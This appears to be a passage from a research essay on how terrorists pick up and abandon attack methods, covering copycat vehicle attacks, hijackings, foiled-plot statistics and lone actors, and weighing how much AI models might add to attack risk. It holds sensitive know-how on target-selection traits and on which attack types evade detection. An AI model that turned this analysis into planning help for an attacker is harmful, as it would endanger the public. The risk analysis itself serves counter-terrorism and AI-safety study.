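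Israeli officials who traced attackers' internet activity told Jenkins and Butterworth that the attackers seemed to have had the idea well before they acted. So the idea was not the last thing these attackers needed. Nobody knows how many other people had the same idea and dropped it.

The September 11 attacks come up often in this debate because the 9/11 Commission, which investigated them for the US government, concluded in 2004 that the most important failure had been one of imagination. It was describing American leaders, who it said had not understood how grave the threat from al-Qaeda was. The attackers had imagined the plot, and the basic idea was older than al-Qaeda. In 1972 three fugitives who had hijacked a Southern Airways flight threatened to crash it into the nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Jenkins and Butterworth call this threat the embryo of the idea behind September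 11. Tom Clancy's 1994 novel *Debt of Honor* ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol.

Defenders have a harder task than attackers because they must choose which of countless imaginable attacks are worth the money and inconvenience of guarding against, whereas an attacker needs only one. So an idea that had been in print for seven years can still surprise a government, and that surprise is weak evidence about whether terrorists lack ideas.

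### Four causes that look alike

An attack in the news can lead to another in at least four ways. Someone may learn of a method they hadn't thought of, or see that a method they already knew about works. They may come to believe that people they admire would approve, or an organisation they want to please may tell them to do it. In all four cases, a quiet period is followed by a rise in attacks, but who should respond and when depends on the cause.

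| Cause | What to expect if it matters most | What happened with vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the idea | A rise after the first wide exposure, even without a success | Little response to the film, the manual or the *Inspire* article |
| Seeing that it works | A rise after deadly attacks, among many kinds of attacker | Jihadist attacks increased after Nice, and attackers with other motives took up the method |
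| Gaining approval | A rise within a movement once it accepts the method | Groups of the 1970s avoided vehicles; far-right attacks on protesters occurred amid online celebration of them |
| Being told to do it | A rise soon after each call, among followers only | Little response in 2010 or 2014, and an unclear one later |

Veilleux-Lepage and Cohen studied 125 attacks from 1987 to 2018. They concluded that attackers take up a method if it seems feasible, legitimate and effective, and that copying is far more common than inventing. In their data, a successful attack appears to make another by the same movement more likely, and a movement appears more likely to use a method after a different movement has used it.

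The evidence is weakest for instruction. Jenkins and Butterworth judge that the jihadist campaign to encourage vehicle attacks failed as marketing. More than eight years of appeals to the three or four million Muslims in the United States had produced two clearly jihadist vehicle attacks there, and jihadists in Europe had carried out 11. Six followed within three months of an Islamic State video in May 2017, but attacks in Stockholm and London had also just been in the news, so either the video or the news coverage could have prompted them.

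Approval of the method matters more, at least to organisations. According to Jenkins and Butterworth, the groups of the 1970s saw guns and bombs as the proper weapons of revolution and would have lost supporters by running down pedestrians at random. Militants in both Palestinian movements knew of the method by 2001, but when the Palestinian bus driver killed eight people that year, Hamas claimed the attack, while Yasser Arafat, who led the Palestinian Authority, called it an accident.

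But approval from their own side can't explain why some attackers copied their enemies. In June 2017 Darren Osborne, who had no history of extremism, drove a van into worshippers outside a mosque in Finsbury Park, London. He said it was revenge for the attack on London Bridge 16 days earlier, in which jihadists had also used a van. Miller and Hayward report that four days after Osborne's attack, a supporter of the far-right group Britain First drove at the owner of a London curry house, and that police near Paris then arrested a man who had driven at a crowd outside a mosque.

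Miller and Hayward explain such sequences using the work of Gabriel Tarde, a late nineteenth-century French sociologist who saw imitation as the basic social process. In his account, people constantly take in the acts, feelings and beliefs of others, then repeat, adapt or reject them, and new communication technology lets this happen between strangers. On this view, a vehicle attack itself attracts imitators, whatever the attacker's ideology. Of the 42 attacks they recorded in 2017, Palestinians carried out ten and jihadists another ten. Four targeted left-wing protesters, four were revenge against Muslims, five grew out of quarrels, and nine had no clear motive or were carried out by people who were mentally ill or suicidal.

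This is good evidence that the method spread among people who had little else in common, and that it needed neither a shared ideology nor a chain of command to spread. It is weaker evidence about what each attacker took from earlier attacks. An angry man who sees a van attack on television may learn something, gain confidence, or just become angrier, and Tarde's theory covers all three. Miller and Hayward call it a tentative framework.

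Attackers can also seem to be imitating each other when they are switching to the same weapon because others have become harder to get. Smuggling explosives became harder after Israel built its barrier in the West Bank, and Jenkins and Butterworth think this partly explains why Palestinians turned to vehicles. Miller and Hayward doubt explanations of this kind, because governments had been protecting likely targets for decades before vehicle attacks rose sharply. Jenkins and Butterworth reply that security also includes making explosives harder to obtain and breaking up conspiracies, which left jihadist groups dependent on isolated volunteers with few resources, for whom a vehicle is one of the few weapons available.

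A wave of vehicle attacks also does not prove that there were more attackers. If Osborne had never heard of the London Bridge attack, he might have stayed at home, or he might have gone to the mosque with a knife. In the second case, the news changed his method without adding an attack, though it could still have added deaths. According to figures that Miller and Hayward quote, vehicles caused 99 of the 189 terrorism deaths in Western countries in 2016, and knives caused seven.

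### How long the effect lasts

Aircraft hijackings rose from 28 worldwide in 1968 to 84 in 1969, according to Jenkins and Butterworth. In a 1986 study of hijackings from 1968 to 1972, Robert Holden found that successful American hijackings led to further attempts but that failed ones had no measurable effect. Failed hijackings also made the news, and viewers could learn the method from them just as well. If people had mainly been learning the idea, the failures should have produced imitators too.

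Hijackings then declined, although people still knew about them. Early hijackers often got asylum, and none of the 225 involved in 1968 and 1969 died, but 21 of the 120 involved in 1972 did. In January 1973 the United States began to screen every passenger, and hijackings dropped steeply. The greater danger to hijackers and the better security came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that danger also explains why vehicle attacks have never multiplied as hijackings did. About 27 per cent of the attackers in their cases died.

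Mass shootings support the same conclusion. Miller and Hayward cite a 2015 study by Sherry Towers and colleagues, which examined American school shootings and shootings that killed at least four people. It found that each one raised the chance of another for about 13 days. Americans already know that mass shootings are possible, and anyone who learned it from the news would still know it after 13 days. Such a brief effect must come from something other than information, perhaps attention, excitement or a sense that the moment has come.

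Vehicle attacks can follow each other even more quickly. In December 2014 a mentally unstable man drove at pedestrians in Dijon, and within 24 hours another man drove into shoppers at a Christmas market in Nantes. French authorities found no political or religious motive for the second attack and believed the first had directly inspired it.

Clusters in yearly data are weaker evidence of imitation than known pairs of attacks such as Dijon and Nantes. Jenkins and Butterworth note that 26 of the 35 attacks in 2018 fell into five clusters, each with five or six attacks in 17 to 28 days. But if 35 attacks were scattered at random over a year, about one in eight would be followed by at least four more within 20 days. Chance alone would therefore produce four or five such runs, though some would overlap. Imitation may well explain part of the clustering.

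The Tylenol poisonings are the strongest evidence that attackers had lacked an idea. Before them, most people had not heard of tampering with medicine, as they had of mass shooting, and press accounts put the number of later incidents in the hundreds. Those counts may be too high, because a scare also produces hoaxes and leads people to report ordinary defects as tampering. But some of the later incidents were real and killed people.

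Even so, people who learned about the method from the news also learned that it had killed seven people, caused a national panic, and left the police without a culprit. Somebody who wanted attention might have thought of poisoning medicine years earlier and dismissed it as unlikely to work. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the copycats needed the idea or the evidence that it could work. The later decline doesn't settle the question either, because manufacturers also added tamper-resistant seals and moved from capsules to tablets, and the government made tampering a federal crime.

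### When warnings gave an enemy ideas

In one case an attacker wrote down where an idea had come from. After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, Alan Cullison of *The Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation.

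The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes Zawahiri's message in English from Cullison's 2004 article in *The Atlantic*. Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly voicing concern about how easy they were to make.

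Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest began earlier than the message implies. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In his account, the inspiration was a real attack rather than a warning. Pita and Gunaratna also describe an al-Qaeda committee for such weapons within a structure the group formalised in the early 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Zawahiri's "only". He may have meant biological weapons in particular,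 or he may have been simplifying to win over a colleague.

Still, Zawahiri had no reason to invent a debt to American officials, and al-Qaeda started its programme the next month, though it never produced a usable weapon. The warnings gave him both the idea and evidence that it would work, because they came from people in a position to know, who said the weapons were devastating and simple to make. The claim that they were simple to make turned out to be badly misleading.

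His case therefore fits with Nice and the hijackings better than it first seems. Films, terrorist manuals and online magazines that merely named a method have rarely led to attacks. People have responded much more to a visible success, and al-Qaeda's leaders may have responded to an assurance of success from a source they believed. So a chatbot that lists ways to cause harm should add little to the effect such lists have already had. A chatbot that convinced someone that a particular method would work for them might add more, although this is an inference from these cases, none of which tests it.

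## Why attackers pass over methods they know

Someone who has thought of a method of attack still has to decide it's worth using. Psychologists have studied this decision mainly in cases of petty revenge, and criminologists in offenders' choices of weapon and target.

### Having an idea and acting on it

The study of malevolent creativity began with terrorism and crime. In *Malevolent Creativity*, Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008) argued that harmful creativity follows the same principles as other creativity and differs only in its purpose. Barnett, Maher and Winter (2021) review this research in *Innovation, Creativity and the Interplay Between Far-right and Islamist Extremism*. They explain that Cropley and colleagues judge a harmful idea much as a designer would judge a product, by how new it is, whether it works, how well made it is and whether it could serve other purposes. A new idea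 that doesn't work isn't creative in this sense, and an idea's novelty fades as defenders learn to counter it.

Gill, Horgan and colleagues (2013), in *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations*, describe terrorist groups as both imitators and innovators. In 2022 Samuel Hunter, one of Gill's co-authors, and other colleagues reviewed the link between malevolent creativity, which is coming up with harmful ideas, and malevolent innovation, which is carrying them out. They found the link tenuous. People who have violent thoughts rarely act on them, and 70 to 90 per cent of creative ideas, harmful or not, come to nothing.

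Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025), who cite that figure in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, found a similar gap in their data. In a typical test, people read about a provocation, such as a neighbour who refuses to pay for promised work, and then invent original ways to take revenge. Two studies also asked participants whether they would carry out their ideas in real life. In one, 18.7 per cent of 107 people said yes, and in the other, 7.1 per cent of 79 did. In the larger study, those who said no had scored higher for malevolent creativity than those who said yes.

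In *Target Personification Influences the Positive Emotional Link*, Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2022) suggest that inventing something harmful can put people in a good mood, which makes them keener to do it. In their experiments, this happened only when people saw the target as human-like. The overall correlation between malevolent creativity and the wish to carry out the ideas was weak, ranging from −0.10 to 0.29 across three studies. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation between people.

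People with a record of harming others don't seem to have better ideas either. *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain?* (Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó et al., 2024) compared 140 inmates of a Romanian maximum-security prison with 122 police officers who worked in and around it and 106 men from the general population. The prisoners reported more malevolent behaviour in daily life than the other men, but they did worse than the police officers at thinking up ways to take revenge. Perhaps the officers had picked up ideas from watching criminals, or were more comfortable with a timed test.

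None of these participants was planning a massacre, and they risked nothing by answering yes or no on a questionnaire. Still, the studies are a reason to doubt that getting a better idea makes a person much more willing to use it. They are also a reason to be cautious about experiments in which people invent harmful ideas with a language model, such as those in Hunter and Elson's *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity* (2025), because a more harmful idea may never lead to an attempt.

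### How often attackers try something new

Terrorists rarely do anything new. *Predicting Novel Terrorism* (Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, 2024) examined 93,110 attacks from 2005 to 2016 and counted an attack as novel if nobody had used the same combination of weapon type, attack type and target type in that country since 1970. Only 3,111 attacks (3.3 per cent) were novel, even though this definition counts a familiar method as new the first time someone uses it in another country.

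Among the 42,252 attacks by a known organisation, the novel ones killed 55 per cent more people than comparable attacks and wounded 78 per cent more, which makes the rarity of new methods harder to understand. But the difference appears only after Lampe and colleagues adjust for region, year, attack type and target type. In the raw data, novelty and deaths have zero correlation. The comparison also includes only the new methods that somebody chose to use. If groups reject methods that look weak, the ones they use will look good, and we can't reliably judge from those how the rejected methods would have performed.

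Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019), in *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, measured novelty differently, by scoring each attack in a large sample. They found three qualities in the scores, which they called novelty, relevance and elegance. An attack was high in novelty if it involved a lot of planning and used a weapon or method that was unique at the time. Novelty had more to do with how attackers struck than with whom, and highly novel attacks were more likely to involve explosives, most of which take expertise and coordination to make and use. The link with explosives is partly a result of how novelty was defined, because explosives usually require planning and planning counts towards novelty. For the same reason, a new method that needs no planning could score low.

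*Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks* (Logan, Damadzic and colleagues, 2021) also used a large sample of coded attacks, this time to study what limits innovation. The first part related novelty and relevance to the weapon and the target, and the second examined how constraints from inside and outside a group showed up in its attacks. Internal constraints pushed attackers towards new tactics, but internal and external constraints could also make attacks fail, so the groups with the most reason to improvise were not necessarily able to do it well.

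Terrorists mostly shoot and bomb because many groups are reluctant to risk trying something new, according to Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*. When they do innovate, they usually modify an existing method to get round a specific obstacle. Habit may matter too. A 2010 study by Michael Horowitz, cited by Barnett and colleagues, found that older groups were less likely to take up suicide bombing. They had surely heard of it, but they would have had to change more to adopt it.

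Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) point out in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* that groups often fail with a new technology at first and later master it, so an early failed attack can be part of learning and doesn't prove incompetence. This applies mainly to organisations that survive their mistakes. A lone actor in a Western city usually gets one attempt and has nowhere to practise, which is a strong reason to choose a familiar method.

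### Cheap, simple and good enough

Criminologists often explain such choices with rational choice theory. On this view, offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however roughly, and pick the option that looks best to them. Situational crime prevention applies the theory by making particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, rather than by trying to change offenders. In *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism*, Clarke and Newman (2007) see no fundamental difference between terrorism and other crime. They argue that analysts should study each form of attack separately, because each depends on different opportunities.

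Clarke and Newman use the acronym MURDEROUS for what terrorists look for in a weapon: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated, and safe for the user. According to the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, the technologies that violent groups find most useful are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Of the 19 items on the two lists, only "destructive" and "effective" are about what a weapon achieves. Most of the others are about how easy it is to get, carry and use.

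Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, note that nobody has validated either list. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found much support for the general approach, but also gaps in data and methods that prevent a full test of MURDEROUS. Because the lists have so many criteria and no weights, they can also explain almost any choice afterwards. For example, either a bomb or a knife would fit, because a bomb is destructive and a knife is uncomplicated.

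Clarke and Newman's companion list for targets is EVIL DONE: exposed, vital, iconic, legitimate, destructible, occupied, near and easy. In a test on British attacks published by ProtectUK, a counter-terrorism advice service, the last four traits better explained which targets attracted attackers than the first four did. So practical convenience may matter more than symbolism, although the test covered few cases.

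Glazzard and colleagues use a parking timer to show what innovation usually looks like. In the 1970s drivers could buy a small Swiss clockwork timer that warned them when their parking was about to run out. The Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, found that it was also a cheap and reliable bomb timer, and used it often. The innovation was to find a new use for a product already in the shops. The man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 also relied on consumer products. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, report that he rented his truck through a peer-to-peer service and scouted the area with smart glasses.

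Two American attacks show why a difficult method can seem not worth the effort. In June 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, with two guns he had bought legally that month. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI later identified the sender as an army anthrax researcher. The anthrax attack took rare training and access, but it killed about a tenth as many people as the shooting.

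This compares only two cases, and the attackers may have wanted different things. Some of the anthrax letters told their readers to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Biological weapons could, in principle, kill far more people than any gunman. But an attacker who chose them would have to spend years on work that would probably fail, for a small chance of a much larger attack, so most people who want to kill would choose a gun.

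### When an easy method disappears

If ease affects only which method people choose, those who lose an easy method should switch to another. If ease also affects whether they act at all, some should give up. The best evidence on this comes from suicide in Britain.

British homes once used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers gradually replaced it with non-toxic gas. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell 35 per cent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were rising in most other European countries. The fall was contrary to what many people had assumed, which was that anyone determined to die would find another way.

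Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, showed that gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas fell. Suicides by other methods generally rose over the same years, so some people may have switched. But the annual total could not have fallen by 2,000 if most people who would have used gas had switched to another method.

The pattern was less clear elsewhere. In Scotland and the Netherlands, the change of gas seemed to have had a smaller effect, according to Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* (1989). They concluded that a coincidental rise in other forms of suicide had hidden the benefit. They may be right, but the rise could also have come from people switching methods. In the United States, according to *The Effects of Detoxification of Domestic Gas on Suicide* (1990), men turned to car exhaust as car ownership grew, but women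 did not. How many people switch therefore seems to depend partly on whether they have an equally convenient alternative.

The lesson for terrorism is that whether people act on even a very strong motive can depend on convenience. But there are good reasons not to apply the British figures directly to terrorism. A suicidal crisis can pass within hours, so a delay may save a life, whereas many terrorists prepare for weeks or months. An organisation can also order its members to use a different weapon. And nobody can remove every knife and car the way Britain removed coal gas from homes. The comparison is probably closest for lone actors in a personal crisis, such as the many vehicle attackers whom researchers describe as mentally unstable, and weakest for disciplined groups.

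Coal gas also shows only what happens when a method gets harder, but the history of dynamite shows the effect of one getting easier. A War on the Rocks review of Cronin's book *Power to the People* (2020) describes how bombings spread as dynamite production spread. Cronin examined 1,291 reports of bombings and found that nearly all came from places less than 150 miles from a high-explosives factory. Access must have mattered, since bombers had to obtain dynamite to use it. But factories also tend to be near cities, mines and railways, where there were more people and more labour disputes, so distance alone can't show how many bombings the factories made possible.

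### What attackers switch to

Criminologists use the term "displacement" for a switch to another method, target or place. Terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to provide figures like those for coal gas, but in some cases attackers changed methods when security improved.

In the 1990s, al-Qaeda's leaders sought sophisticated chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After September 11, 2001, pressure from Western governments forced them to hand control to scattered cells and affiliates. According to Gill and colleagues, as summarised by Barnett and colleagues, the cells sought cruder devices for more modest aims. Counter-terrorism had pushed the group towards methods that needed less organisation, though it had not ended the attacks. Israel's West Bank barrier may likewise have pushed some Palestinians from attacking with explosives to attacking with vehicles.

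Displacement can also happen with a single attacker. Taheri-Azar, the North Carolina driver, used a car only after giving up on a handgun permit. The permit process didn't prevent his attack, but it probably saved lives, because nobody died. The substitute isn't always less deadly, though, since the truck in Nice killed more people than most bombs do.

Case histories like these make displacement look more common than it is, because databases and court records include attackers who switched methods but not people who met an obstacle and gave up. Hijackings fell after the United States began to screen passengers, but a count of hijackings can't show whether would-be hijackers turned to other kinds of attack.

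### Effort and the number of attempts

Intent and difficulty are therefore not independent. A simple version of rational choice theory shows how they are connected:

*a person tries if: chance of success × how much they want the result > effort and risk*

People act on their own estimates of all of these. Help with execution can raise the chance of success and reduce the effort. Either change can lead someone to try an attack they would not otherwise have tried, even if they want the result no more than before. Intent is always willingness to do something of a certain difficulty, so the same person may be willing to carry out a plan that takes a weekend but not one that takes a year.

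Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people know of a method that takes three months' work. Ten would put in the three months, 90 would put in only three weeks, and 900 would give up after a day. Ten people therefore try, and if 2 per cent of them succeed, there are 0.2 attacks a year on average. If an AI model then cuts the work to three weeks, the 90 try too. The model also doubles the original ten's success rate to 4 per cent, but the 90 are less committed and only 1 per cent of them succeed. The average rises to 1.3 attacks a year, six and a half times as many, and most of the increase comes from people who would not have tried before.

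An experiment with paid volunteers could detect the doubled success rate but not the extra 90 people, because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the task. So a measured improvement in success may understate the effect on attacks.

How much it understates the effect depends on how many people are like the 90, and the rarity of simple attacks suggests that number is limited. Knife and vehicle attacks take almost no effort, yet nearly all sympathisers never attempt them. Anyone who wanted to kill and was held back only by the work involved could have used a knife. The people who would attack only if larger attacks became easier must therefore be more unusual. They see no point in anything as small as a stabbing and have so far found anything larger too hard. There may be very few of them, but they would choose the methods that can kill the most people.

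A model could also raise the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to work. Glazzard and colleagues borrow the term "false affordance" from design research for a tool that seems to offer something it can't deliver, such as a chatbot that makes a difficult weapon sound manageable. The chatbot might persuade people who would otherwise have done nothing to start building the weapon. It might also lead others to abandon a knife attack they could have carried out and work on a weapon they could not finish. The extra attempts would add to the harm and the abandoned knife attacks would reduce it, so total harm could rise or fall.

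## Why conventional plots fail

Most people who choose a method and begin preparing never carry out an attack. Somebody finds out, the weapon doesn't work, the plan is bad, or the plotter loses their nerve. Technical advice might fix a faulty weapon or a bad plan, but it would do much less for someone who has confided in an informant. How much an AI model could help plotters therefore depends partly on which of these causes stops the most plots.

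### Completed, failed and foiled

In *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson sorted 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 by how they ended. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, published the report.

They call a plot completed if the plotters took it to the last step, and successful if the planned physical act took place, however many people it hurt. A plot to plant a bomb would be completed but not successful if the bomb was planted but didn't explode. They call a plot failed if the plotters made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds, and foiled if someone else, such as the police or a relative, intervened. One plot can fall into several classes, because part of it may succeed while another part doesn't.

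| How the plot ended | Plots |
|---|---|
| Foiled | 83 |
| Successful | 15 |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 |
| Failed and foiled | 7 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Partly successful, partly failed, partly foiled | 2 |
| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 |

The figure of 83 is what remains after subtracting the other classes. Outsiders intervened in 99 of the 121 plots, or 82 per cent. The plotters' own mistakes or second thoughts played a part in only 16, and six plots failed for that reason alone. Mechanical faults and changes of mind are in the same class, so readers can't tell from the totals how many plotters had devices that failed and how many gave up.

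Counts of foiled and failed plots can understate how much incompetence matters, because police who arrest someone early never learn whether the bomb would have worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plots have a fatal technical fault, and that police stop 80 plots out of 100. Of the 20 that go ahead, ten fail and ten succeed. An analyst would count 80 foiled plots and ten failures, although 50 of the 100 plots would have failed without police action. An AI model that halved the fault rate would raise the number of successful attacks from ten to 15. The increase would be 50 per cent whatever share of plots the police stopped.

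The foiled category also includes plots that were stopped because of poor planning. Someone who asks an undercover officer for a weapon has made a serious mistake, but START counts the plot as foiled rather than failed.

Crenshaw and colleagues had enough information to say when 114 plots were discovered. Of these, 61 were discovered while the plotters were still only communicating their intent. The authorities halted 13 of the 61 at once and 21 while the plotters were trying to acquire the means to attack. They let another 12 run to the final step. Most of those 12 were stings, in which undercover officers supplied weapons that couldn't work and waited for the suspect to collect or use them.

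Surveillance was the main reason 36 per cent of the 83 foiled plots failed, and informants were the main reason for another 29 per cent. But some of the people they caught may never have been capable of an attack. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, a study comparing jihadist killings with unsuccessful plots, reports that the FBI regards these arrests as counter-terrorism successes, while civil liberties groups suggest that people who plot alongside informants may be fundamentally unlike real terrorists. If the critics are right, many of the foiled plots would have come to nothing anyway.

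Thirty of the 114 plots went undetected until the attack was under way. Across the whole dataset, 25 plots had at least some success. If most of those were among the 30, as seems likely, then undetected plots usually worked, at least in the sense that the shooting or stabbing took place. Technical advice could then do little to raise the number of successful attacks by people like these. It could still make their attacks deadlier, which START's definition of success doesn't measure, or help them with something more complicated.

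### Bombs, groups and the risk of discovery

Almost half of the American plots involved explosives and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones, although START doesn't give a success rate for each weapon.

European plots follow a similar pattern. In the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, the text of a keynote lecture, Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment reports that most of the jihadist plots that derailed did so because security services stepped in, though some plotters made amateurish mistakes or had a change of heart. Nesser has kept a chronology of jihadist plots in Europe since 2003. He looks for good evidence of who the plotters were, what they meant to attack and what material steps they had taken, and leaves out any plot that is vague on all three.

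Nesser cites a 2016 study by his institute, which found that single attackers went undetected in 57 per cent of cases and groups in 26 per cent. The security services were especially likely to stop groups that wanted to use bombs or combine several weapons. The Heritage Foundation (2017), an American think tank, found that explosives were the most common choice in European plots and especially lethal when they worked. Knife attacks were very hard to stop, and vehicle attacks were both lethal and hard to stop.

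A longer plot with more people in it gives the authorities more to notice. Schneier made this argument in 2010, writing that conspiracies are hard to hold together and that even the September 11 plot only just succeeded. Brent Smith and colleagues later counted the preparatory acts before 476 terrorist incidents in the United States and found three times as many for groups as for lone actors. So a bomb plot may fail more often than a stabbing even when the plotters are equally competent.

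Counts of attacks therefore misrepresent what terrorists try to do. Nesser and Thomas Hegghammer compared a database of attacks with datasets that also include foiled plots, to estimate what share of plots never becomes an attack. They put it at about 75 per cent in the United States, or three foiled plots for every attack, and about 50 per cent in Europe. (Nesser also speaks of two foiled plots per European attack, which would be 67 per cent.) British authorities foiled 74 per cent of plots and French authorities 41 per cent, and Nesser and Hegghammer had no firm explanation for such differences between countries. Some of the variation probably comes from classification, as in Europol's figures.

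In 2006 British police stopped a plan to bring down several airliners over the Atlantic. According to Nesser, it could have killed more people than all jihadist attacks in Europe since the 1990s, but the Global Terrorism Database, the standard record of attacks, doesn't include it.

Death tolls don't simply rise with sophistication, though. Nesser's *Military interventions, jihadi networks, and terrorist entrepreneurs* (2019) reports that jihadists in Europe turned towards cars and knives between 2014 and 2017, and that nearly half of the plots in those years involved a single person. More plots than ever went undetected. Jihadists killed at least 345 people in Europe from 2014 to 2018, compared with at least 267 in the previous 20 years. Simple attacks don't account for the whole rise, since a trained team killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, but the truck driver in Nice killed 86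 without such a team.

### How lone actors prepare

Studies disagree about how often lone actors succeed. START found that true "lone wolves" were behind only 14 per cent of American jihadist plots, but that 63 per cent of the definite and possible lone-wolf plots had some success. That is about 12 of 19, compared with 13 of the other 102 plots. Other American research has found that lone actors complete fewer of their attacks than groups do.

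START's definition probably explains part of the difference. It excludes anyone who met fellow conspirators or "people they assumed to be like-minded", which includes undercover officers. A man who plots alone but then confides in an informant therefore doesn't count as a lone wolf. Those who do count are partly people who had already avoided the most common way of getting caught.

Lone actors in Europe often seem to carry out their attacks but fail to kill anyone. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *Lone actors as challenge for P/CVE* (2021) cites a study of 120 cases from 2000 to 2014, in which one in four plots and one in three attacks killed someone. If both fractions are roughly right, about three-quarters of the plots became attacks, and two-thirds of those attacks killed nobody. Lack of skill may have been a bigger obstacle for these people than the police. However, some of them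 may not have meant to kill, and the study would not include plots that the police stopped quietly.

Most lone actors are not secretive. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 of them and found that other people generally knew about their extremist beliefs and possibly about their intention to use violence. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) recorded 198 details of each person's behaviour before the attack in 55 cases from Europe and North America, most of them from the same dataset. Most of these people were poor at keeping their plans secret and gave away their motives or abilities, generally months or even years ahead. Most also depended on others to stay motivated and to gain the ability to attack.

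These 55 people may have been more careless than the average lone actor, because Schuurman and colleagues chose the cases with the richest information about preparation, which made them less likely to include careful plotters who left few traces. The team had police files for only five cases, all Dutch. One researcher did all the coding, and the team did not formally check whether a second would have agreed.

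Relatives and neighbours may know something about a plot and still not report it. START attributes 14 per cent of foiled American plots to tips from the community and only 3 per cent to tips from family.

*Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) gives figures on preparation that fit a sample of 49 people. About 45 per cent became more careful about security as they planned, including two-thirds of the jihadists but only 18 per cent of the right-wing extremists. This is compatible with Schuurman's finding, since someone can get better at security and still be bad at it. Only 16 per cent had any hands-on training, while 82 per cent learned from online sources. In 71 per cent of cases, investigators found bomb-making manuals in the person's home or on their property.

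Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, is the usual example of how dangerous a lone actor can be. Chatham House (2016) attributes his success to organisation, discipline and patience, and warns against assuming that other lone actors have them. Other effective attackers in its dataset, such as the gunman who killed seven people in Toulouse and Montauban in 2012, used simpler plots and killed far fewer people. An AI model could supply some of the organisation, but patience and discipline have to come from the attacker.

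### Manuals and practical skill

Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They conclude that the main barriers were in execution. If plotters had mainly lacked written instructions, complex attacks should have become much more common as instructions spread.

The manuals did reach people who wanted to use them. Besides the lone actors, Gill and colleagues had also studied 227 terrorists based in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2013. *Terrorism and the internet*, a review of this research, reports that 54 per cent had used the internet to learn and 32 per cent to prepare an attack. In a follow-up, lone actors were 2.64 times as likely as group members to learn online, and people planning to use homemade bombs were also more likely to do so. Owning a manual doesn't mean that someone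 studied it, and none of these figures compares plotters who had one with otherwise similar plotters who didn't. But the figures rule out the simplest explanation for the missing surge, that would-be bombers never found the instructions.

Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) offers a better explanation. Kenney uses the Greek word *techne* for abstract technical knowledge, which people can write down and pass on, and *mētis* for tacit knowledge, including the ability to adjust to a particular situation. He argues that the internet spreads *techne* well but *mētis* badly, and that this is one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had made so little use of the internet for training.

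Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, reached a similar view in 2008 after studying the training material on jihadist websites. She found a great deal of material but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train anyone online. She described the internet more as a library that sympathisers stocked and used themselves than as a virtual training camp. In 2013 she published a study of an online bomb-making course for beginners. Remote instruction of this kind is older than AI, but it requires a student and an instructor who meet on a forum to trust each other as strangers.

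Evidence about foreign fighters also suggests that practice matters. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by Hegghammer which found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to join a plot at home, but the plots they joined were more likely to kill. Fighting abroad may have taught them skills that can't be learned from a manual. They may also have been more committed to begin with or had better contacts.

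The history of manuals is therefore good reason to doubt that another copy of the same instructions would add much, even if an AI model rewrote them more clearly. But it can't show that a lack of knowledge in general was never the obstacle, because policing and explosives controls also changed over those decades, and nobody knows how many complex attacks there would have been without the manuals.

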